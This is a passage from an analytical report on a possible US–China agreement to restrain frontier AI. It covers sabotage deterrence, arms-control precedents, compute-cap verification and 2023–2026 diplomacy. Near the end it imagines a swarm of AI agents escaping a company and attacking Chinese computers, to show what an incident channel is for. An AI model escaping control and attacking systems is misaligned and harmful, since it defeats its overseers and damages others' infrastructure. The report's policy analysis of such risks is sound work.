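The threat to resume development is believable under ordinary rivalry, because a country that discovered a secret project would want to race anyway. To respond in time, it would need to have kept its data centres, because Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale one takes about two years to build. The MIRI draft would help by allowing data centres to keep running existing models, although engineers might have to restore the fast connections that large training runs need.

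The threat to resume development is weaker when both governments are afraid of losing control of AI. Resuming would expose the honest country to the danger that made it sign, so its rival might doubt that it would follow through. The honest country could resume more slowly and carefully, but then it might not catch up.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a harsher form of enforcement that does not require a treaty. It argues, as Katzke and Futerman also did, that a country that saw its rival close to superintelligence would have a strong reason to disable the project, because its own survival would be in danger whether or not the rival kept control of the system.

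Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physically attack data centres. If each government expected the other to do this, neither would gain by starting a crash programme. This would be joint restraint based on fear, without inspectors.

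*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the mutual threat of sabotage as a possible default, but one that can be stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and is capable of sabotaging it. Hidden sites make the first condition hard to meet, and a country can't sabotage a project it hasn't found. An agreement could help, since a register of data centres and regular inspections would leave fewer places to search. The threat of sabotage therefore works better alongside verification than as a substitute for it.

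The precedents for sabotaging another country's programme are not very encouraging. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. None of the three targets had nuclear weapons when its programme began, whereas the United States and China both have them now and could retaliate.

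*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that covert sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working as companies get better at protecting frontier projects. Deterrence would then depend on threatening to strike data centres with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. A government that expected such a strike might move its projects to hidden or fortified sites, making them harder for inspectors to check.

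A threat of attack also needs a clear trigger. Barnett writes that nobody knows how to measure whether a system is capable enough to set off the development of a catastrophically dangerous one. Without an agreed limit, one government might attack a project that the other considered ordinary research. A compute cap would at least give both governments a clear limit, even if the danger did not begin exactly there.

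### How much certainty is enough?

No arms treaty has had perfect detection, and an AI agreement would not need it to deter cheating. With the payoffs used earlier for ordinary rivalry, a 50% chance of getting caught was enough. That is the chance of getting caught at any point in a secret project's life, which can be much higher than the chance in any one month.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that inspectors and intelligence agencies have a 10 percent chance each month of discovering a hidden site with 100,000 H100s. If each month's chance is independent of the others, this is how often they would discover it in time:

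| Time the secret project needs | Chance of discovery before it finishes |
| --- | --- |
| 5 months | 41% |
| 1 year | 72% |
| 2 years | 92% |
| 4 years | 99% |

The same inspectors would catch almost every four-year project but fewer than half of the five-month ones. One year of tenfold progress could cut a project from nearly four years to five months, so verification that was ample when an agreement began could soon be inadequate. Inspectors would also have to discover the project early enough to leave time for a response.

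A government must also decide how sure it needs to be before accusing its rival. It could resume its own research on a strong suspicion, but its allies would join in sanctions only if they believed its evidence. To justify attacking a nuclear power's data centre, it would want to be nearly certain, but it would have to strike before the project succeeded, when the evidence might still be weak.

Even if neither country attacked, a government that resumed development after a false alarm would wreck an agreement that was working. It could first demand an inspection and ask the other country to switch off the suspect chips in the meantime. If the suspicion proved wrong, the other country would have lost a few weeks of computing. If the accused country refused, the accuser would have a better reason to act.

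## What does the record of arms control show?

Rival governments seldom agree to limit weapons they are competing to build (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023). But some agreements lasted for decades, and a few were between governments that had recently come close to war.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

The usual explanation for failure is fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this is incomplete, since a country can always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they like. Governments refuse because of what else the inspectors would learn. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also finds out how to attack it. An agreement that relies on inspections can therefore work only if

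least monitoring that would deter cheating ≤ most monitoring the inspected country can safely allow

An arms control agreement needs more monitoring if cheating would bring a quick advantage or if the banned activity looks like ordinary civilian work. But a country can allow less monitoring without endangering its security if inspectors have to enter buildings that hold other secrets, or if it is a closed society with more to hide. The tension between monitoring and secrecy disappears when satellites and spies can see enough from outside. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on missiles. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos, and the two countries signed an agreement limiting missiles without any inspections.

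In Iraq, the trade-off contributed to a war. The government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections, especially of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that handled both his personal security and the concealment of weapons work. Saddam had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government could presume cheating when its rival refuses to cooperate over AI, but the Iraqi case is a reason not to rely on that presumption.

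Another of Coe and Vaynman's results seems to contradict Aschenbrenner's argument about breakout. If monitoring revealed cheating and nothing else, an agreement would always be possible, even if a cheater could gain a decisive advantage quickly and its rival could respond only slowly. Suppose China broke an agreement and the United States found out at once. The United States would face the same race it would have faced without an agreement, and both countries would have avoided the cost of racing until then.

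Aschenbrenner's worry still applies if complying with the agreement makes a country slower to respond to cheating, for instance because its research teams have broken up, or if the cheating country can prepare in secret and choose when to start.

### Where AI fits

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later asked why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. As Katzke and Futerman explain, Vaynman and Volpe's answer depends on two properties: distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, which reveals a great deal if the technology is widely used.

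Missiles in silos are easy to recognise and have only a military use. A uranium enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but inspectors learn little there about the rest of a country's armed forces, so many governments have tolerated close inspection. Drones and cyber weapons are hard to tell apart from civilian technology, and inspecting them could reveal other military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a dead zone for arms control and expect military AI to have the same problem. They think governments might do better to agree on how they will behave than on what they may build, though violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done.

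*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions and rates AI the hardest to control on every one, partly because software is unobservable and almost anyone can enter the field. This describes AI software in general fairly well but frontier training poorly, because frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips from a few factories. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes several proposals that would control chips much as existing treaties control the material for nuclear bombs.

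A compute cap also makes distinguishability less important, because it would apply to both military and civilian training runs, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the years between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. This would have made limits on armies much easier to check, but might have done too much damage to their economies. A compute cap involves the same trade-off, and it will be harder to accept as large training runs become more valuable.

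Integration, where permitted and forbidden work go on in the same facility, is a harder problem to solve. According to a commentary in the security magazine War on the Rocks, the trade-off is most severe when inspectors must enter such facilities. A large data centre could easily be one, since the same chips can be used to train a model, answer customers' queries and do military work.

Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They think the two countries could accept a worse trade-off in an agreement limited to superintelligence, which is consistent with their view that neither would gain by racing to build it. If leaders don't share that view, the narrower agreement is not much easier to reach.

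### Six agreements

These agreements differ in how easily outsiders could see a violation and in how much access governments gave each other.

| Agreement | What it limited | How countries checked | Did they keep it? | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Size, guns and total tonnage of large warships | Spies and press reports | Mostly, for over a decade | Japan left in the mid-1930s |
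| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | All nuclear tests | Distant sensors | Yes, for almost three years | The Soviet Union openly resumed testing |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Distant sensors | No clear violation | Still in force |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Making and keeping biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale | Still in force |
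| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, and satellites | Yes at first, but Russia later tested a banned missile, according to Washington | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Long-range nuclear weapons ready for use | Shared data, satellites and up to 18 inspections a year | Apparently, though inspections stopped in 2020 | Expired in February 2026 |

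The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty needed no inspectors because battleships took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of any new one. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces because inspectors would have seen how few weapons it had. A site with 100,000 AI chips is more like a battleship than an aircraft factory because it would be hard to hide, but one with 10,000 might escape notice.

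The naval treaty had two other weaknesses that an AI agreement could share. Countries spent less on large warships but kept arming in other ways, just as companies under a compute cap would put more effort into better training methods. The treaty also allowed Japan only three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, and Japanese resentment of that ratio helped end the treaty. This supports Salib's prediction that China would not accept permanent second place.

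### Stopping nuclear tests

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, without a formal agreement, while they negotiated a treaty. Lamberth and Scharre note that informal and even unspoken restraint has often worked. But at the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so within days. It carried out dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground tests in two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until the following April.

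Better detection would have made little difference, because Moscow announced what it was doing. Moscow gained an advantage because it had prepared, though not a decisive one, since both countries already had large arsenals. American commanders remembered this, and when the Senate considered the 1963 treaty, they asked the government to keep laboratories and test facilities ready. A country that paused AI development could also stay ready by keeping its data centres running and its research teams together.

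The 1962 Cuban missile crisis gave the American and Soviet governments their first real impetus to pursue nuclear arms control, according to *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, a history published by the American Foreign Service Association. They wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes without inspections. The United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, so the negotiators banned all tests except those underground.

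Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no clear case of a country violating a test ban, although there is mixed evidence of a secret test in 1979. But the 1963 ban allowed underground tests, and well over half of all nuclear tests took place after that year, nearly all underground. An AI agreement could similarly cap large training runs and leave out small experiments that inspectors can't find. That would be riskier than the 1963 compromise, because small experiments could produce training methods that make a compute cap useless, whereas underground tests didn't weaken the ban on tests in the air.

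### Signing and cheating

The Biological Weapons Convention is the best historical evidence for the claim that an authoritarian government would sign an agreement and ignore it. The Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme after signing and employed tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that appeared to be civilian. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from a scientist who defected in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect. Russia admitted to it in 1992.

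The United States was willing to sign the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections because it had already given up biological weapons in 1969, when it judged them to be of little military use. An American government is unlikely to judge frontier AI that way, so it would probably not accept an AI agreement without inspections. The Soviet Union complied much better with treaties that had inspections. Neither superpower is widely thought to have tried to keep far more weapons than those treaties allowed, which would have been the worst violation.

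### Designing inspections that both sides could accept

In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, American negotiators proposed inspections at any time in any missile-related facility. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories that made other secret weapons.

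By 1987 the American and Soviet governments had settled on a much narrower agreement. One difficulty was that the banned Soviet SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The Americans devised a sensor for the factory gate that could detect whether a departing missile was an SS-20 without revealing the design of the permitted missiles. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but thought it could not hide enough to matter. Soviet leaders decided that their generals had been resisting inspections mainly to conceal waste and incompetence.

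The MIRI draft treaty would have developers show inspectors all the code and data for some training runs, which is closer to the proposal that failed. Shavit's snapshots and the Oxford team's neutral data centre are closer to the sensor at the gate. Neither is ready for use between governments, and the sensor's task was easier because missiles, unlike training runs, have a fixed shape.

The INF Treaty had been in force for 26 years when Washington accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, but the United States took another five years to withdraw. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The delay did not prove disastrous with a medium-range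 missile, but the same reluctance would be far more dangerous if a lead of months in AI could be decisive.

### What nuclear inspectors have caught

Baker's study covers agreements to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties between Washington and Moscow, and test bans. In each category, the strongest verification system has no known major failures. This is encouraging, but few governments are known to have tried to cheat under those systems, and undetected violations would not appear in the record.

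Weaker inspection systems did fail. Until the 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, concentrated on sites that governments had declared. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under inspection without the agency noticing. Some of Iraq's secret work took place in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Other governments learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after it lost the 1991 Gulf War.

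Many countries have given the IAEA much wider powers to investigate suspicious sites, but it still depends on tips from intelligence agencies to find them. American and Soviet inspectors visited only declared sites, and both countries relied on satellites and spies to find hidden ones. An AI agreement would probably also need inspectors to check known sites and intelligence agencies to look for hidden ones.

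Governments don't always use the powers they negotiate. Members of the treaty banning chemical weapons can demand a challenge inspection, but Baker and colleagues report that none has ever taken place. The MIRI draft assumes that governments would be much more willing to use their powers.

AI inspections would also be harder to time than nuclear ones. The IAEA plans its visits around how long a country would need to turn diverted material into a bomb, and typically inspects every one, three or 12 months. A large AI training run might take only a week, so monitoring would have to be continuous.

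Baker thinks the foreseeable obstacles to verifying large-scale AI training would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors overcame, provided that certain preparations are made first, including the development of affordable ways to check chips without revealing what the chips are computing. Nuclear inspections have protected secrets by simple means. Under New START, for example, soft covers hid the design of warheads while inspectors counted them.

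Governments would also have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could easily extend. Every strong system for verifying nuclear agreements grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA at first inspected only research reactors. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites in 1972, allowed inspections of medium-range missiles in 1987 and extended them to long-range missiles in 1991.

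That history is a good reason to start soon, even with something modest. But progress may be slow. The superpowers took 19 years to go from monitoring each other by satellite to inspecting each other's most important weapons. The IAEA got its wider powers only after Iraq's near success in building a nuclear weapon frightened governments into acting.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Private companies build most frontier AI and sell it to the public. Inspecting private industry has some precedent, since the IAEA checks commercial nuclear plants. Countries without nuclear weapons feared that this would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and the nuclear powers eased that fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. But no government asked its nuclear industry to give up anything like the $3 trillion a year that Amodei can imagine AI earning.

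In a separate paper on AI, NIPP (2026) argues that treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. This is a strong objection to banning military AI while leaving civilian AI alone, but a weaker one to a cap on computing power, because inspectors can count chips.

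AI also changes faster than anything these treaties covered. A limit on warheads meant much the same in 2026 as it had in 2010, but a compute cap would soon be out of date. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could confirm that a missile was gone by watching workers destroy it, but software can be copied, so nobody can be sure that a deleted model is gone. The record therefore supports limiting future training more than eliminating existing models.

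Baker adds that uranium enrichment releases distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, while AI leaves no obvious equivalent. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to work out what a computer is doing. But the supply chain for advanced chips is far more concentrated than uranium's, and the largest data centres are hard to hide.

### Agreements between enemies

Distrust did not prevent the Cold War agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the test ban ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they agreed to limit missiles less than three weeks after American forces mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. In 1987, the year of the INF Treaty, Ronald Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet violations of earlier agreements.

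The United States and the Soviet Union did not need the same motives to agree on arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) identifies three reasons to negotiate: to disarm, to make war less likely by keeping the military balance stable, and to gain an advantage. Policymakers have often pursued several at once, as Richard Nixon's administration did in its 1972 treaty on missile defences. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that the superpowers also used arms control to protect their joint dominance of world politics. The United States and China might likewise want to keep the most dangerous AI out of others' hands, which would make an agreement more attractive to them, though not necessarily to everyone else.

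China was not a party to any of the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow. It has joined the biological and chemical weapons conventions, and international inspectors visit Chinese chemical plants under the chemical convention. But it has never accepted a negotiated cap on its nuclear arsenal, and the 2024 US–China statement on human control of nuclear weapons did not limit how many either country could have.

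China's absence has become an obstacle to arms control agreements between the United States and Russia. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts that Biden extended New START for five years in 2021 without conditions, although some experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to further talks. As the treaty neared its end, Vladimir Putin offered to keep respecting its main limits while the two sides negotiated a replacement. Trump declined, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that included China, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

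When New START expired in February 2026, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months. By August the two countries were not talking, and Moscow saw no point in making new proposals, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

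Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) explains that China has resisted a three-way treaty with the United States and Russia, pointing out that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association was unimpressed because the three countries have held such a dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. As of December, there were still no negotiations on limits.

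China might accept a cap on AI even though it refuses to cap its nuclear weapons. A freeze on nuclear arsenals would leave China behind, whereas a low compute cap would restrict American companies more than Chinese ones, at least at first. NIPP similarly warns that slowing everyone else down suits China while it is trying to catch up. If so, China might accept a common cap more readily than the United States would.

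## What have the two governments agreed since 2023, and what does each want?

The US and Chinese presidents have discussed AI at five meetings since 2023, and officials have held further talks. These have produced a plan for an incident channel, a promise to keep talking and several statements that people should stay in control. None of this limits how capable a model either country may build, how much compute its companies may use or how fast they may work. Neither government has publicly proposed such a cap to the other, so nobody can yet test whether China would accept one more readily than the United States.

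Both countries endorsed one international declaration on AI safety in 2023. Their other agreements on AI risks are bilateral, and each government described them in its own separate statements. The exception is the newest, which is known only from one American official's account.

| Date | Occasion | Outcome on AI | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | Declaration by 28 countries, not binding |
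| November 2023 | Biden and Xi in California | The two governments would hold talks on AI | Both announced it |
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | None | Talks took place once |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both published it |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | A plan for an intergovernmental dialogue | Announced, nothing signed |
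| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | The dialogue and an incident channel | Each published its own text |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Humans must be involved in major military action | Bessent reported it, but China's published accounts leave it out |

### Talks under Biden

Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit over the objections of some British politicians, and Beijing sent a vice-minister of science and technology. On the first day, China and the United States endorsed the declaration on AI risks. On the second day, the United States and a smaller group of countries that did not include China agreed with leading companies that governments should test new models before release.

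Two weeks later Biden and Xi met in California and promised government talks on AI. The talks took place six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and lasted a day. Technology officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

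Published accounts suggest that Washington wanted to discuss the dangers of AI separately from the competition over chips, while Beijing considered the chip controls one of the main AI problems between the two countries. That disagreement continued after Biden left office. After the November 2026 summit, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) still listed AI chips and export controls among the big unresolved disputes.

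The two governments found it easier to agree on measures that required few concessions. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the United Nations, and that July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI.

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons was more specific, and both governments published it in nearly the same words. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022 and urged China and Russia to follow. China did so about two years later, when the US and Chinese presidents met, though it may already have had the same policy. Neither side offered a way to check the promise. Doing so would require inspecting nuclear command systems, which are among the most closely guarded secrets in either country.

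After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the two governments' public positions on AI diverged. At an AI summit in Paris that February, China joined about 60 countries in signing a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Official interest revived when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two presidents agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. They also discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing, as Stan noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

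Experts disagreed about how useful this would be. The AI governance centre at Fudan University (2026) thought the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising and that the meeting had put AI into a more pragmatic framework. The American and Chinese specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

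The summit's main slogan was "strategic stability". In arms control, the term usually means that neither side would gain by striking first, which would be a natural starting point for joint restraint. But the presidents applied it to the whole relationship between their countries. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the two governments' summaries and concludes that they meant different things by it. Washington presented a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for how the two countries should treat each other.

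The September agreement came out of trade diplomacy. On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for economic talks and also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

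Xi arrived in Washington days later. The White House published the results late on 25 September, and China published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant parts of both. The quoted passages are nearly identical except for the term used for the technology and the timing of the next meeting.

| | American text | Chinese text |
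| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but China kept writing "artificial intelligence" in its own text. The name matters little, but the difference shows that each government felt free to describe a shared agreement in its own way. Under a compute cap, a similar difference over what counts as "training" could let one side do something the other thought was banned.

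Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so the two governments must have counted some earlier meeting as part of the dialogue. That meeting might have been the July talks in which Chinese officials defended distillation, or the New York meeting.

Neither text mentions limits, tests or inspections. Analysts who spoke to the Associated Press still thought the agreement was useful, because working groups can keep disputes from escalating (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) described the dialogue as an achievement, but listed technology competition as one of the unresolved questions.

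### What happened in Shenzhen?

Nine days before the presidents met again, Bessent told an audience in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the two sides to compare tests and share ways of keeping human judgement in command, The Straits Times reported.

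The official Chinese account of the summit is much vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", Trump's term, which the account uses only when reporting his words. The two governments also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which could eventually cover AI.

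Trump told NBC News that he and Xi thought it would be positive to have guardrails, at least minimal ones. When asked what those would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump: Kunstig intelligens blev drøftet med Xi* (2026), a Danish newspaper report based on Reuters.

The claim about military AI came from Bessent on 20 November, in an interview with CNBC. AsiaOne carries three versions of it from the same conversation:

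- Humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.
- Neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

These would have very different effects. The first would cover a drone choosing a target, but the third would not if a general had approved the operation beforehand, even if software then chose every target. None of the three settles what counts as "major" or whether the person involved must be able to refuse.

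Bessent was in Shenzhen and had no obvious reason to invent an agreement, but Xinhua did not mention one in its accounts, and Xi's remark about human control was about AI in general. The Lima statement covers less but is firmer, because Beijing published it too. The presidents seem to have discussed the principle and agreed on it without settling on a text. The principle would probably require little change from the United States, since a Pentagon directive from 2012 already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

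It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November met as a separate session. Neither Xinhua's two accounts nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions one. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may have counted the presidents' own conversation as the dialogue.

Trump and Xi are due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting this year. Reuters expected tariffs to be the main unfinished business there. Any news on AI is more likely to come from the two presidents than from the G20 as a whole, because the United States has asked the group not to govern AI.

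### The incident channel

The incident channel is the most practical of these outcomes. Bessent wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly when one of its models is involved in a serious incident. But as of mid-November, neither had said publicly who would receive a warning or what would happen next, as EconoTimes pointed out in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what kind of notification each side would give.

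Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline in 1963 with a signed memorandum that specified the cable route and the equipment at each end, and it was working within about ten weeks. About the same time has passed since the September summit, and neither the American nor the Chinese account of Shenzhen mentions the AI channel opening.

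Even if a line works, the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. The September summit included a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces. That might help, but the Chinese statement gave few details on this either.

If a swarm of agents from an American company escaped and began attacking Chinese computers, a quick warning from Washington would help Beijing tell an accident from a deliberate attack and let Chinese engineers start blocking the swarm sooner. But Washington would be admitting an embarrassing failure, and to be useful, the warning might have to describe what the agents could do and which weaknesses they were exploiting. The same trade-off between transparency and security, on a larger scale, has made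 arms control rare. Washington would also need the company to report the incident before it could warn anyone.

The channel could still contribute to joint restraint. Officials who had exchanged a few honest warnings would have some reason to trust the next one, and if both sides answered, either could ask about a suspicious data centre before accusing anyone. Shared incidents might also persuade sceptics, since an incident helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down. The channel would bring none of these benefits if both governments used it only for problems the other had already noticed.

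### What does Washington want?

Trump has opposed slowing AI development more consistently than he has opposed talking. In September he told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). On the morning of the Washington summit he posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China's position was the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Eight weeks later his tone changed and he approved minimal guardrails, but he and Xi had not defined them, so it is hard to call this a change of policy.

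His officials object especially to international institutions. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, supported dialogue with China in September but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". He rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, Stan reported.

That does not strictly rule out joint restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles without creating a global authority, and two countries could also cap training compute. But a cap would require inspections of American data centres, and under the MIRI draft treaty the inspectors would include Chinese inspectors working for an international body. An administration that wants the G20 to leave AI alone would find that very hard to accept.

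Bessent has explained most clearly how talks fit with competition. He wants the two countries to manage shared dangers while American companies keep their lead. He called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. His position allows for joint restraint through incident warnings, bans on certain uses and perhaps shared tests, but not through a cap that American companies would reach first.

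Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar take an opposing view, and in September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for it, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

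Even the narrower ban would go further than Amodei's proposal, which would slow that process without forbidding it. An American law could not stop Chinese companies, so the usual objection that the US would fall behind applies in full. The bill would fit Tegmark's idea of national bans that need no treaty. For now, it matters to diplomacy mainly because it gives Beijing a reason to think American policy might change. It might also lead Beijing to wait for Washington to restrain itself without getting anything in return.

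### What does Beijing want?

Xi sounds more favourable to limits than Trump does. At the Washington summit he spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interpreted this as some openness to setting boundaries. According to China's account of the talks, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), he also told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

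China had already called for AI to remain under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. The same document opposed "technological monopolies" and measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology, which are Beijing's usual terms for American dominance and export controls. A government can also promise human control while training larger models every year if it believes its engineers can manage them, and American companies make much the same promise.

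Trump's claim that China also wanted to leave AI alone is hard to dismiss, because Xi did not ask for a slower pace or a cap in any of the remarks that the two governments published from the 2026 summits. But the claim doesn't match the tone of Xi's remarks, and Beijing has not publicly confirmed it.

Beijing has been more definite about who should make the rules, and wants the United Nations at the centre. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, with its headquarters in Shanghai. In September 2026 a foreign reporter at a Chinese foreign ministry briefing described such a body as recently established. The reporter said the new dialogue with Washington seemed closer to the American approach, which covers only safety and warnings, than to China's broader one, and asked whether Beijing was changing its position. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered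 that China had always favoured the United Nations as the main channel, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik. Xinhua's Japanese service reported that he also said China was willing to keep talking to the United States.

So Beijing has accepted a narrow bilateral channel without giving up on a multilateral one. The multilateral channel is attractive to China because most members of the United Nations have no frontier AI companies and would like access to the technology, and many may sympathise with a country that cannot buy the best chips. A compute cap would be hard to negotiate quickly there, but the channel could become useful later, because a cap agreed between the United States and China would eventually have to cover other countries too.

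China's priority at home is to get AI into use. In April 2025 Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. That August the government published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A ban on superintelligence would not obviously interfere with that plan, but a low compute cap might if factories and hospitals needed better models than the cap allowed.

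### Beijing's answer to Amodei

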